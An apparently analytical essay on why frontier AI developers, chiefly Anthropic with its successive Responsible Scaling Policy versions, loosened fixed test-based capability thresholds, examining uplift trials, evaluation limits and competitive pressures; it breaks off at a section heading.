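# Why frontier AI developers moved away from fixed, test-based capability thresholds

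## What developers promised about capability thresholds, and what they changed

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their own models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

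The early frameworks were based on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have stated protections in place before going further. Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running dangerous-capability tests, also called evaluations, which range from quick question sets to long trials in a working laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an early description of this scheme, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. METR wanted developers to specify which observations would make further scaling unsafe, and to be ready to pause if their protections fell behind.

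By 2026 developers relied largely on their own judgment to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and what they had to do if it had. There are four main explanations. The tests may have been too immature to support fixed thresholds. Competition and cost may have made the promised responses unaffordable. Developers may have wanted to avoid firm promises that new laws could enforce. Or they may have designed the original commitments badly. More than one of these may be true, so it matters exactly what changed.

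### One threshold, from test to safeguard

METR's 2023 example was a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through biology protocols. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to stop developing further models with such abilities until its security was adequate.

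Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the 2026 rewrite, included a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy such weapons. The threshold concerned uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. Anthropic compared an attacker who had full access to the model with one who had only the online resources of 2023, both with funding and up to a year.

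Anthropic began testing when a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It defined this as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts both raw computation and better algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements after training. Staff then tested versions of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and tried to draw out whatever abilities a realistic attacker could. They also informally forecast how far results would improve before the next round of testing. They put their findings in a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, used to decide whether the model was safely below the threshold. A finding that it was is called a rule-out. Without a rule-out, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".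 This is called a precautionary designation, because the model gets the stronger protections when nobody can show that it does not need them.

For CBRN-3 those protections were AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third in a series of safeguard packages. Its deployment standard required several layers of defence against misuse, attacks by Anthropic's own testers to find gaps, and fast fixes for anything that got past the defences. Its security standard required protecting the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and most other attackers short of a state specifically targeting the company. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. If it could not meet ASL-3 at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or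 greater ability until it met the security standard.

Anthropic went through this sequence in practice in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3. Announcing the next major version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models had sometimes clearly approached a threshold while the company was unsure whether they had passed it, and that it had taken the precaution in those cases. It attributed this uncertainty to the science of evaluation, which it said could not yet give decisive answers. The resulting measures included classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

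### Three things that can change

A developer can change three parts of this arrangement separately. The definition of the threshold sets which ability counts and how much of it. The test link is the rule for deciding from a test result whether a model has crossed the threshold. The consequence link is the rule for what the developer must do if it has. A threshold is fully fixed and test-linked only if the developer has written down both links before the model exists.

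Before 2026, Anthropic had changed its threshold definitions, the tests for them and the consequences of reaching them, usually with little public notice. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its policy loosened the role of tests by replacing prespecified evaluations with an affirmative case, a reasoned argument that the model was far enough below the threshold. The same version changed the consequences of autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt. Reaching that level had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but now it prompted only further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3. In March 2025 Anthropic added a weapons threshold for help to state programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. Two months later it removed sophisticated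 insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

The explanations do not apply equally to the three parts. Weak tests are a good reason to loosen the link between a threshold and test results, but a much poorer reason to withdraw a promise about what happens once a model has clearly crossed the threshold.

### The frameworks, edition by edition

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted what Anthropic calls "broadly similar frameworks" within months of the first RSP, though the designs differed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in beta in December 2023, graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below once mitigations were in place, and would continue to develop only those that scored high or below. These limits were explicit, but the grades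 were defined by prose descriptions, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision on the advice of an internal safety group. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion. It also replaced the limits on scores with a requirement for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which depends on someone's judgement of what is sufficient.

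Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 was less strict to begin with. The company described Critical Capability Levels, planned tests to warn it before a model reached one, and committed to drawing up a response plan when a test gave a warning. In 2025 it mostly added to the framework, with recommended security levels in February and a new Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September.

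Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. Four smaller revisions followed, and the fourth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

| Edition | From test to finding | What follows a crossing | What changed from the edition before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | Prespecified evaluations, with a set safety buffer | Stricter ASL, or a pause until it is ready | First edition |
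| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | An affirmative case for safety; without one, "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold | Required Safeguards, with interim measures or a pause if they are late | Test link; consequence link for autonomous replication; definitions |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Analysis in Risk Reports; Anthropic determines whether a model has crossed | ASL-3 protections stay; stronger ones become industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone | Consequence link above all; definitions; test link for AI research |
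| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, plus a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | Definitions of the AI research and novel weapons thresholds |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Graded scorecard; leadership decides | No deployment above medium, no further development above high | First edition |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evaluations plus expert judgment; leadership decides | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | Consequence link; definitions |
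| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Early-warning tests | A response plan | First edition |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 editions | Early-warning tests | A response plan, with recommended security levels | Consequence link, which became more specific; definitions |

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

The largest change concerned pausing. Until February 2026, Anthropic presented the RSP as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It then removed that promise and the rules on halting training, and instead listed two situations in which it would delay development or deployment. The first is when it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then delay as needed until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it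 has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then delay until it had matched them.

The case that most people worry about, in which a careless rival is close behind, falls between the two, and Anthropic made no promise to delay there. "Highly capable" in this passage refers only to the threshold for automated AI research, so neither delay commitment applies to a model that is dangerous only because it helps with weapons. Anthropic softened the effect slightly in April, when it wrote in its update log that it remained free to pause wherever it saw fit and had been under version 3.0 as well, though any company has that freedom with or without a policy.

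Anthropic also stopped defining higher safety levels in advance. It still uses the ASL labels for protections it already operates, but for future abilities it now considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It kept ASL-3 and committed to maintaining or improving those protections regardless of what competitors do. Williams and Freund stress that it did not weaken any mitigation already in force.

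Anthropic changed its plans for the next level of protection. In 2025 it had written that it expected to require ASL-4 deployment and security standards for models that could help state weapons programmes. In version 3.0, it planned protection against novel chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, and policy recommendations for governments. Version 3.0 put security at roughly RAND's SL4 level, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries, in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors lagged, but now starts lower and raises it if they do more or if it has a clear lead.

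The AI research thresholds changed in all three respects at once. Version 2.2 set two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. A model crossed AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to provide ASL-3 security and make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A model crossed AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which Anthropic quantified as fitting two years of growth in effective compute into one. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, multiplying a 4.2-fold annual rise in training compute by a 2.8-fold gain from algorithms and a threefold gain from work after training. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 squared, or about 1,000-fold.

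Version 3.0 kept only this second, more distant threshold. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and with it the duty to produce the affirmative case, although Anthropic recommends a similar "strong argument" to the industry as a whole. The company's own response to crossing the remaining threshold became ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review.

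Anthropic also shifted the burden of proof, a change that has drawn less comment than the pause. Under version 2.2, a model was treated as over the threshold whenever Anthropic could not show that it was under it. Under version 3.0, the research threshold applies "at the point where we determine" that a model could compress two years of progress into one. Uncertainty used to trigger the safeguards, but as version 3.0 is worded, a model has not crossed the threshold while Anthropic remains unsure.

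Two new documents were meant to compensate. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal, which was to build an internal method for breaking its own weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027 and "moderate confidence", and reported it complete on 6 October. The second is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it went ahead. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Williams and Freund welcomed both documents but observed that Anthropic "will effectively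 be grading its own homework".

Anthropic also revised its list of dangers. It added sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with the passage on cyber operations, which version 2.2 had listed only as an ability under study. Anthropic gave no reason for the removals. Williams and Freund guess that it came to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe.

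The definitions have continued to change since. In May 2026 Anthropic raised the ability required by its novel weapons threshold, from helping "significantly" to being able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The same revision lowered the harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse, so it is hard to say whether the threshold became looser or stricter overall.

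Anthropic revised the AI research threshold in April and again in July. It now applies if models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress runs, or is expected to run, at double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. A footnote explains that if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, doubling the pace would bring a gain of roughly 81-fold. Anthropic also ruled that the threshold would not apply if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to both thresholds at the front. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had now met the research threshold,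 based on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's July models had already met it.

### How fixed the early thresholds were

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy tied capability thresholds to tests more rigidly than any later version. It specified evaluations in advance, required the board to approve them, and called for a sixfold buffer between the model under test and the danger level. It also set the effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities at 1% of compute. Anthropic dropped these requirements in October 2024, sixteen months before the rewrite that attracted the criticism. Anthropic said at the time of the change that predefined tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often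 for the board to approve each one. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

Anthropic's definitions were loose from the beginning of version 2, as it admitted in footnotes. For CBRN-3, it wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and relied on a confidential list of worrying abilities. It also wrote that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. "Significantly help" is a matter of degree, so no test score could settle it without somebody's judgment. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already made the final determination about whether a model had crossed a threshold, as they do today. Version 2.2 also included an instruction about what to do when that judgment was uncertain, which version 3.0 lacks for AI research.

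Anthropic wrote detailed requirements for ASL-3 and met them, but it was less specific about what higher thresholds would require. For ASL-4, it said it planned "to add more information about what those entail in a future update", then removed the tiers without publishing one. Anthropic says it left the higher levels largely undefined on purpose, until it knew more. A footnote also contained an escape clause that would have let it relax its safeguards if a competitor proceeded without equivalent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, acknowledged that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though readers could easily think it had bound itself.

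"Retreat" is a fair word for the changes to the pause, state-proof security and the affirmative case on automated research, because Anthropic had publicly stated what it would do or expected to do and then withdrew it. The word fits ASL-4 deployment standards badly, because Anthropic abandoned only a label with no content. Loosening the link to tests was also a retreat, but it happened in 2024. How binding the pause was is still disputed. Karnofsky speaks of "implied" commitments, while others argue that the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund worried less than most about losing it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

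## The case that the tests could not support fixed thresholds

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring its policy in February 2026: its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the highest safeguards were difficult to meet alone. On the first, it wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly. When models failed, the company could argue that they knew too little to help anyone build a weapon. It can no longer argue this, but passing the tests does not show that a model is dangerous, because a model that does well on exam questions may still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic calls this position a "zone of ambiguity".

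A model that cannot answer a virologist's questions is unlikely to guide an amateur through virology, so a low score on a knowledge test is good evidence of safety. But a high score is not enough to show that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge.

In May 2025, Anthropic published its report on the tests it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. The report, called a system card, separated rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it is above one. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need human participants and are much harder to run. But the rule-out tests were becoming less useful. Human experts average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten that average, and Anthropic considered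 the test saturated, meaning that a high score was no longer informative.

Other results conflicted. Opus 4 outscored experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic had set the limit at 27, and two older models had outscored experts on 18. Anthropic had little confidence in this result because the human grading was unreliable. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled out concern and a score above 80% would have confirmed it. The model scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Anthropic published cut-offs for most of these tests but no rule for combining them, so someone had to decide what the mixed results meant.

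### Why uplift is hard to measure

Researchers cannot measure uplift by testing the model alone, because it depends on what people could have done without the model. They usually estimate it by randomly giving some people the model and others only the internet, then comparing how many in each group succeed.

A developer that knows both success rates still has to choose how to compare them. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% with it, the uplift is twofold, or five percentage points. If the rates are 40% and 45%, the uplift is still five points but only about 1.1-fold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

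The success rate without the model can change even when the model does not. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed with the search engines of 2023 and 10% with a new model, a twofold uplift. If 10% could already succeed with a rival's public model, the new model adds no uplift over what is available, although it is as capable as before. Anthropic's 2023 baseline does not rise with each release, but no laboratory can recreate the internet of 2023. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now contain AI, so a group without AI is hard to create. It adds that people in that group can use a chatbot at home after hours, whereas the control group in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug.

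The result also depends on whom researchers recruit and how well those people use the model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team of Amazon staff and outside specialists, sought biology participants who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. A different group might gain much more or much less from the model. Thresholds for state weapons programmes or novel weapons need trials with experts, who are harder to recruit. Success at original research is also harder to define than success at a known procedure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that the incentives researchers offer can dramatically affect how participants perform.

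Finally, nobody can test the harm itself. Researchers can ask people to write attack plans or do harmless laboratory work that resembles part of an attack, but someone must then judge how much the substitute reveals. Gupta and colleagues call this artificiality "irreducible", since no ethical study could let participants carry out their plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a small pilot, recommends basing what a study measures on an explicit model of the risk. Fixed, test-based thresholds require "go/no-go" decisions with a single unambiguous answer, and the paper points out that uplift studies do not currently feed into such decisions.

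### Anthropic's trial of written attack plans

Anthropic had tried to set a fixed threshold for Opus 4. It gave groups of 8 to 10 outside participants up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that uplift of fivefold or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk, and that uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable.

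The control group averaged 25% (±13 points), participants with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13 points), and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4. All participants made errors that Anthropic classed as critical failures. Opus 4 was below the 2.8-fold cut-off, so applying the cut-off mechanically would have cleared it. Anthropic decided instead that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", and this contributed to its precautionary choice of stronger safeguards.

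The arithmetic supports Anthropic's caution. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have meant a 2.8-fold uplift. With so few people in each group and such varied scores, a difference of 2.5 points could easily have arisen by chance.

The upper cut-off may have been impossible to reach. If scores stop at 100%, a control average of 25% limits the ratio to fourfold, so no model could have reached the required fivefold, however dangerous it was. A raw gain of 0.8 would also have been impossible, if that means 80 percentage points. Anthropic could use this trial to clear a model or to leave the question open, but not to show that a model had crossed the threshold. It also called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, and said it had applied a similar cut-off anyway to be conservative.

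### The laboratory trial

A written plan leaves out practical laboratory skill, which many specialists regard as the main barrier for amateurs. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a first attempt to measure it, a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. The company saw no evidence of uplift, though all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the major developers use to share safety work.

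*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reported a randomized trial in February 2026, six days before Anthropic's new policy took effect. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced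 them.

The team's preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and with nine successes in total, only a very uneven split would have been.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. They succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, with the widest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range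 from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%.

Several of the general difficulties appeared in this trial. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues concluded that novices may have struggled to use the models effectively, and warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

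The team also changed criteria it had set in advance. It loosened the requirement for passing the first task on the second day, because few people were meeting it. After the laboratory work ended, but before anyone knew which group had done what, it cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, which participants could not have reached with the materials supplied. These corrections were reasonable and documented, but they suggest that a developer is unlikely to choose the right threshold two years ahead.

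### What a fixed rule would have made of the result

Suppose a developer had set a rule beforehand that a model needs stronger safeguards if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 contains 2, so the trial cannot show whether the model meets that threshold. The developer can reach a decision only if its rule also specifies how to handle uncertain results, and different ways of handling them lead to different decisions.

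| Rule written in advance | Result for an estimate of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
|---|---|
| Crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| Crossed only if the whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed |
| Cleared only if the whole interval is below 2 | Not cleared |
| Cleared only if the whole interval is below 2.8 | Cleared |

The last row uses the lower cut-off from Anthropic's trial of written plans. The two trials measured different things, so Anthropic could not simply have applied the same number to both. Still, Hong and colleagues showed that, for the models of mid-2025, an average uplift above about 2.6-fold on such tasks is unlikely. Anthropic calls the results ambiguous, but Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in a METR (2026) post that they were "very informative" because they surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk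 somewhat.

A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the size required is daunting. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. That is about 860 in all, more than five times as many as took part. If AI raised success only from 5% to 7%, close to the 1.4-fold estimate, each group would need about 2,200.

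The required groups are this large because success was so rare. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% would take only about 80 people per group. Hong and colleagues planned for 75 per group because they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed for a companion study, predicted 12% and 27%. All of them were far too optimistic about beginners, and nobody could have known that without running the trial. A future team can do better by giving people more time or by measuring how far they get instead of whether they finish. Hong and colleagues tracked progress through 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them.

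Time is a harder constraint than sample size. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but this trial took four people more than a year to organise and run. Righetti wrote that four new frontier models came out while it was running. By the time such a study is finished, the models it tested are out of date. Anthropic gives this as a main reason why the evidence remained ambiguous.

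To address the mismatch, Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that developers apply to every model in between. He accepts that a model might be on sale for some months before a trial shows that it needs stronger protection. He considers this tolerable only if the stakes are not too high and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download. His scheme would restore a usable link between tests and thresholds if the quick tests can still distinguish between models, but models already outscore the experts on many of those tests.

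### A developer that fixed its criteria in advance

Amazon's study shows that a developer can write a complete test link and apply it. Before a model's release, Gupta and colleagues assessed it in all four weapons fields, with 527 participants who spent a day or two writing attack plans. Some worked only with a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

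Under the main criterion, the difference on at least one measure of plan quality had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once, and at least 10% of the measure's scale. Both conditions had to hold for people starting from nothing and for people revising an existing plan. Three other criteria covered the quality of the model's instructions and the plans' estimated chances of success.

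Only the radiological field met all the criteria. Amazon then added training data aimed at the weakness and updated its content filters. When it retested the model with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded them. This is close to the process the early safety frameworks promised, in which a test result would lead developers to add safeguards before release.

In the same study, reviewers rated the model's instructions as expert-level in at least 19% of plans in every field, and in 69% of the chemical ones, above the preset threshold of 10%. Yet Amazon found no material uplift in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. High scores for knowledge did not predict whether people would write better plans, which supports what Anthropic says of its quick biology tests.

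Amazon got clear verdicts partly because it put the burden of proof on showing uplift. Its criterion requires a statistically significant difference, so an unclear result counts as no uplift. That approach would have cleared the models on the main result of the laboratory trial. The same data would not have been enough to clear them under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which put the burden the other way. A small or noisy study therefore favours release at Amazon, whereas it favoured stronger safeguards at Anthropic. Gupta and colleagues also chose some of their cut-offs in discussion with specialists, and expect to recalibrate them as models improve. Their study is therefore good evidence that a developer can fix a rule in advance, but weaker evidence that the rule reflects real danger.

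### How much weak tests explain

Developers could have foreseen much of this in 2023. Anthropic's first policy already included a sixfold safety buffer, which makes sense only if the company expected its tests to be imprecise. A trial by the research organisation RAND, using models from the summer of that year, compared teams planning biological attacks with and without AI and found no significant difference. The trial had 15 teams, according to Gupta and colleagues, and anyone reading it could see that small planning exercises were unlikely to settle whether AI helps people plan such attacks.

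The developers then did little to improve matters. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers what seven developers had reported by July 2025. It lists only one such trial, Anthropic's, though some of the other six may have done work they did not publish. The large laboratory trial began only in June 2025, a month after Anthropic found that it could no longer rule out that its model had reached the threshold. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. He thinks the trial should have happened earlier.

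In the developers' defence, Righetti blames a shortage of people able to run such studies more than a lack of money. Laboratory trials of this length had no precedent in the field, and even specialists badly misjudged in their forecasts what novices could do. Anthropic could also reasonably have expected the quick tests to last longer, since for a time they did rule out danger. This excuses the failure of particular tests better than the late start on a replacement. A company that knows its release decisions will depend on a measurement has every reason to start developing it before needing it.

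Uncertainty supports a wider margin as much as a looser rule. Engineers who do not know the strength of a beam usually make it thicker. Anthropic's earlier default of precautionary designation worked the same way. Under that default, the laboratory trial is enough to decide whether a twofold threshold triggers safeguards. It does, because the trial's interval includes values above 2. If weak tests were the whole problem, Anthropic could have kept the default everywhere and accepted some unnecessary safeguards.

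The best reply is that a default like this stops responding to evidence. If no practical test can show that a capable model is safe, the limits of testing will put every later model over the threshold, whatever it can do. False alarms also do harm, such as when classifiers refuse to answer legitimate scientists. And Anthropic had hoped to use each crossing to persuade governments and competitors to act, which is hard when the company itself is unsure that a crossing has occurred. However, the strength of this reply depends on what the default requires. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost. It objected to the default at higher levels, where a false alarm might mean halting development, and there the argument is more about how much to give up for precaution than about the quality of the tests.

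Weak tests therefore justify loosening the link between test results and thresholds, but not the link between thresholds and consequences for models that are clearly over the line. Anthropic could answer that the two links depend on each other, because a severe consequence is sensible only if the trigger is reliable, and a company that pauses over an ambiguous result will fall behind its competitors without convincing anyone of the danger. This is a fair reason to attach milder consequences to ambiguous results, but Anthropic could have done that and still kept its promise to pause when results were clear. Instead, it dropped the promise in both cases. Even with a perfect test, whenever a model was clearly over the line and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have had to choose between stopping alone while its competitors carried on and going ahead.

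## The case that competition and cost drove the change

Anthropic decided not to promise that it would pause alone, and competition could have led to that decision in two ways. The commercial explanation is that developers loosened their rules because the rules threatened their revenue, funding or market position. The collective-action explanation is that a developer that sincerely wants to reduce risk concludes that pausing alone would make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. Either motive would lead a company to drop the same promise, and the people who made the decision may well have felt both. The clearest difference is that a company that objects only to pausing alone should want limits that bind every developer, whereas a company protecting its revenue should mostly prefer no limits.

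### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic made the collective-action argument in version 3.0 of its policy, saying that every frontier developer adds to the risk of a catastrophe, so a pause by one does little if the others carry on. If a careful company stopped to build better safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes this passage and finds some truth in it, but calls it a spurious reason to stop leading by example. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same argument to TIME, saying that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

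The argument depends on quantities that nobody has measured, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a careful company in the lead would run a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival would run a 10% risk. If the careful company pauses and the rival takes the lead, the risk doubles. But the pause might also alarm governments and rivals into slowing down together, which we can suppose would cut the risk to 2%. If the probability of that response is s, the expected risk after a pause is 2s + 10(1 − s) per cent, which is below 5% only if s is greater than about 63%. If the rival's risk were 6% instead of 10%, s would only need to exceed 25%.

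A company's decision to pause alone depends heavily on how much worse it thinks its rivals are, and every company is likely to judge itself too favorably. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. If each leading developer considers itself the careful one, they can all argue against pausing alone, and none of them will stop.

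The other main disagreement is over whether anyone would respond to a pause. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted action. They doubt that a Risk Report that admitted to unacceptable risk but justified the release anyway would have the same effect. Karnofsky expects that a pause in today's political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks that the company leading a race is better placed to propose a truce than one that has dropped out.

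Karnofsky goes further. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer joint restraint and fears only that the others won't hold back too. If he is right, a voluntary agreement is unlikely to hold, and only governments could bind everyone.

Anthropic wrote in its February announcement that it had always expected some safeguards at the higher thresholds to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time it reached those thresholds, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help coordinate a response. Instead, governments moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. Early supporters of responsible scaling policies had also said that voluntary promises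 would not be enough. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which argued for the policies, rejected the idea that they could replace regulation, partly because not every developer was likely to adopt them.

To show how hard the highest requirements were to meet, Anthropic quoted a RAND report that calls its top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved into its advice for the whole industry was roughly SL4, one level lower, so the quotation is little evidence of whether Anthropic could have met the standard it gave up. Karnofsky also disagrees with the announcement about the role of politics. He wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were old news and had not prompted the revision, which he attributes mainly to flaws in the original design.

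### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

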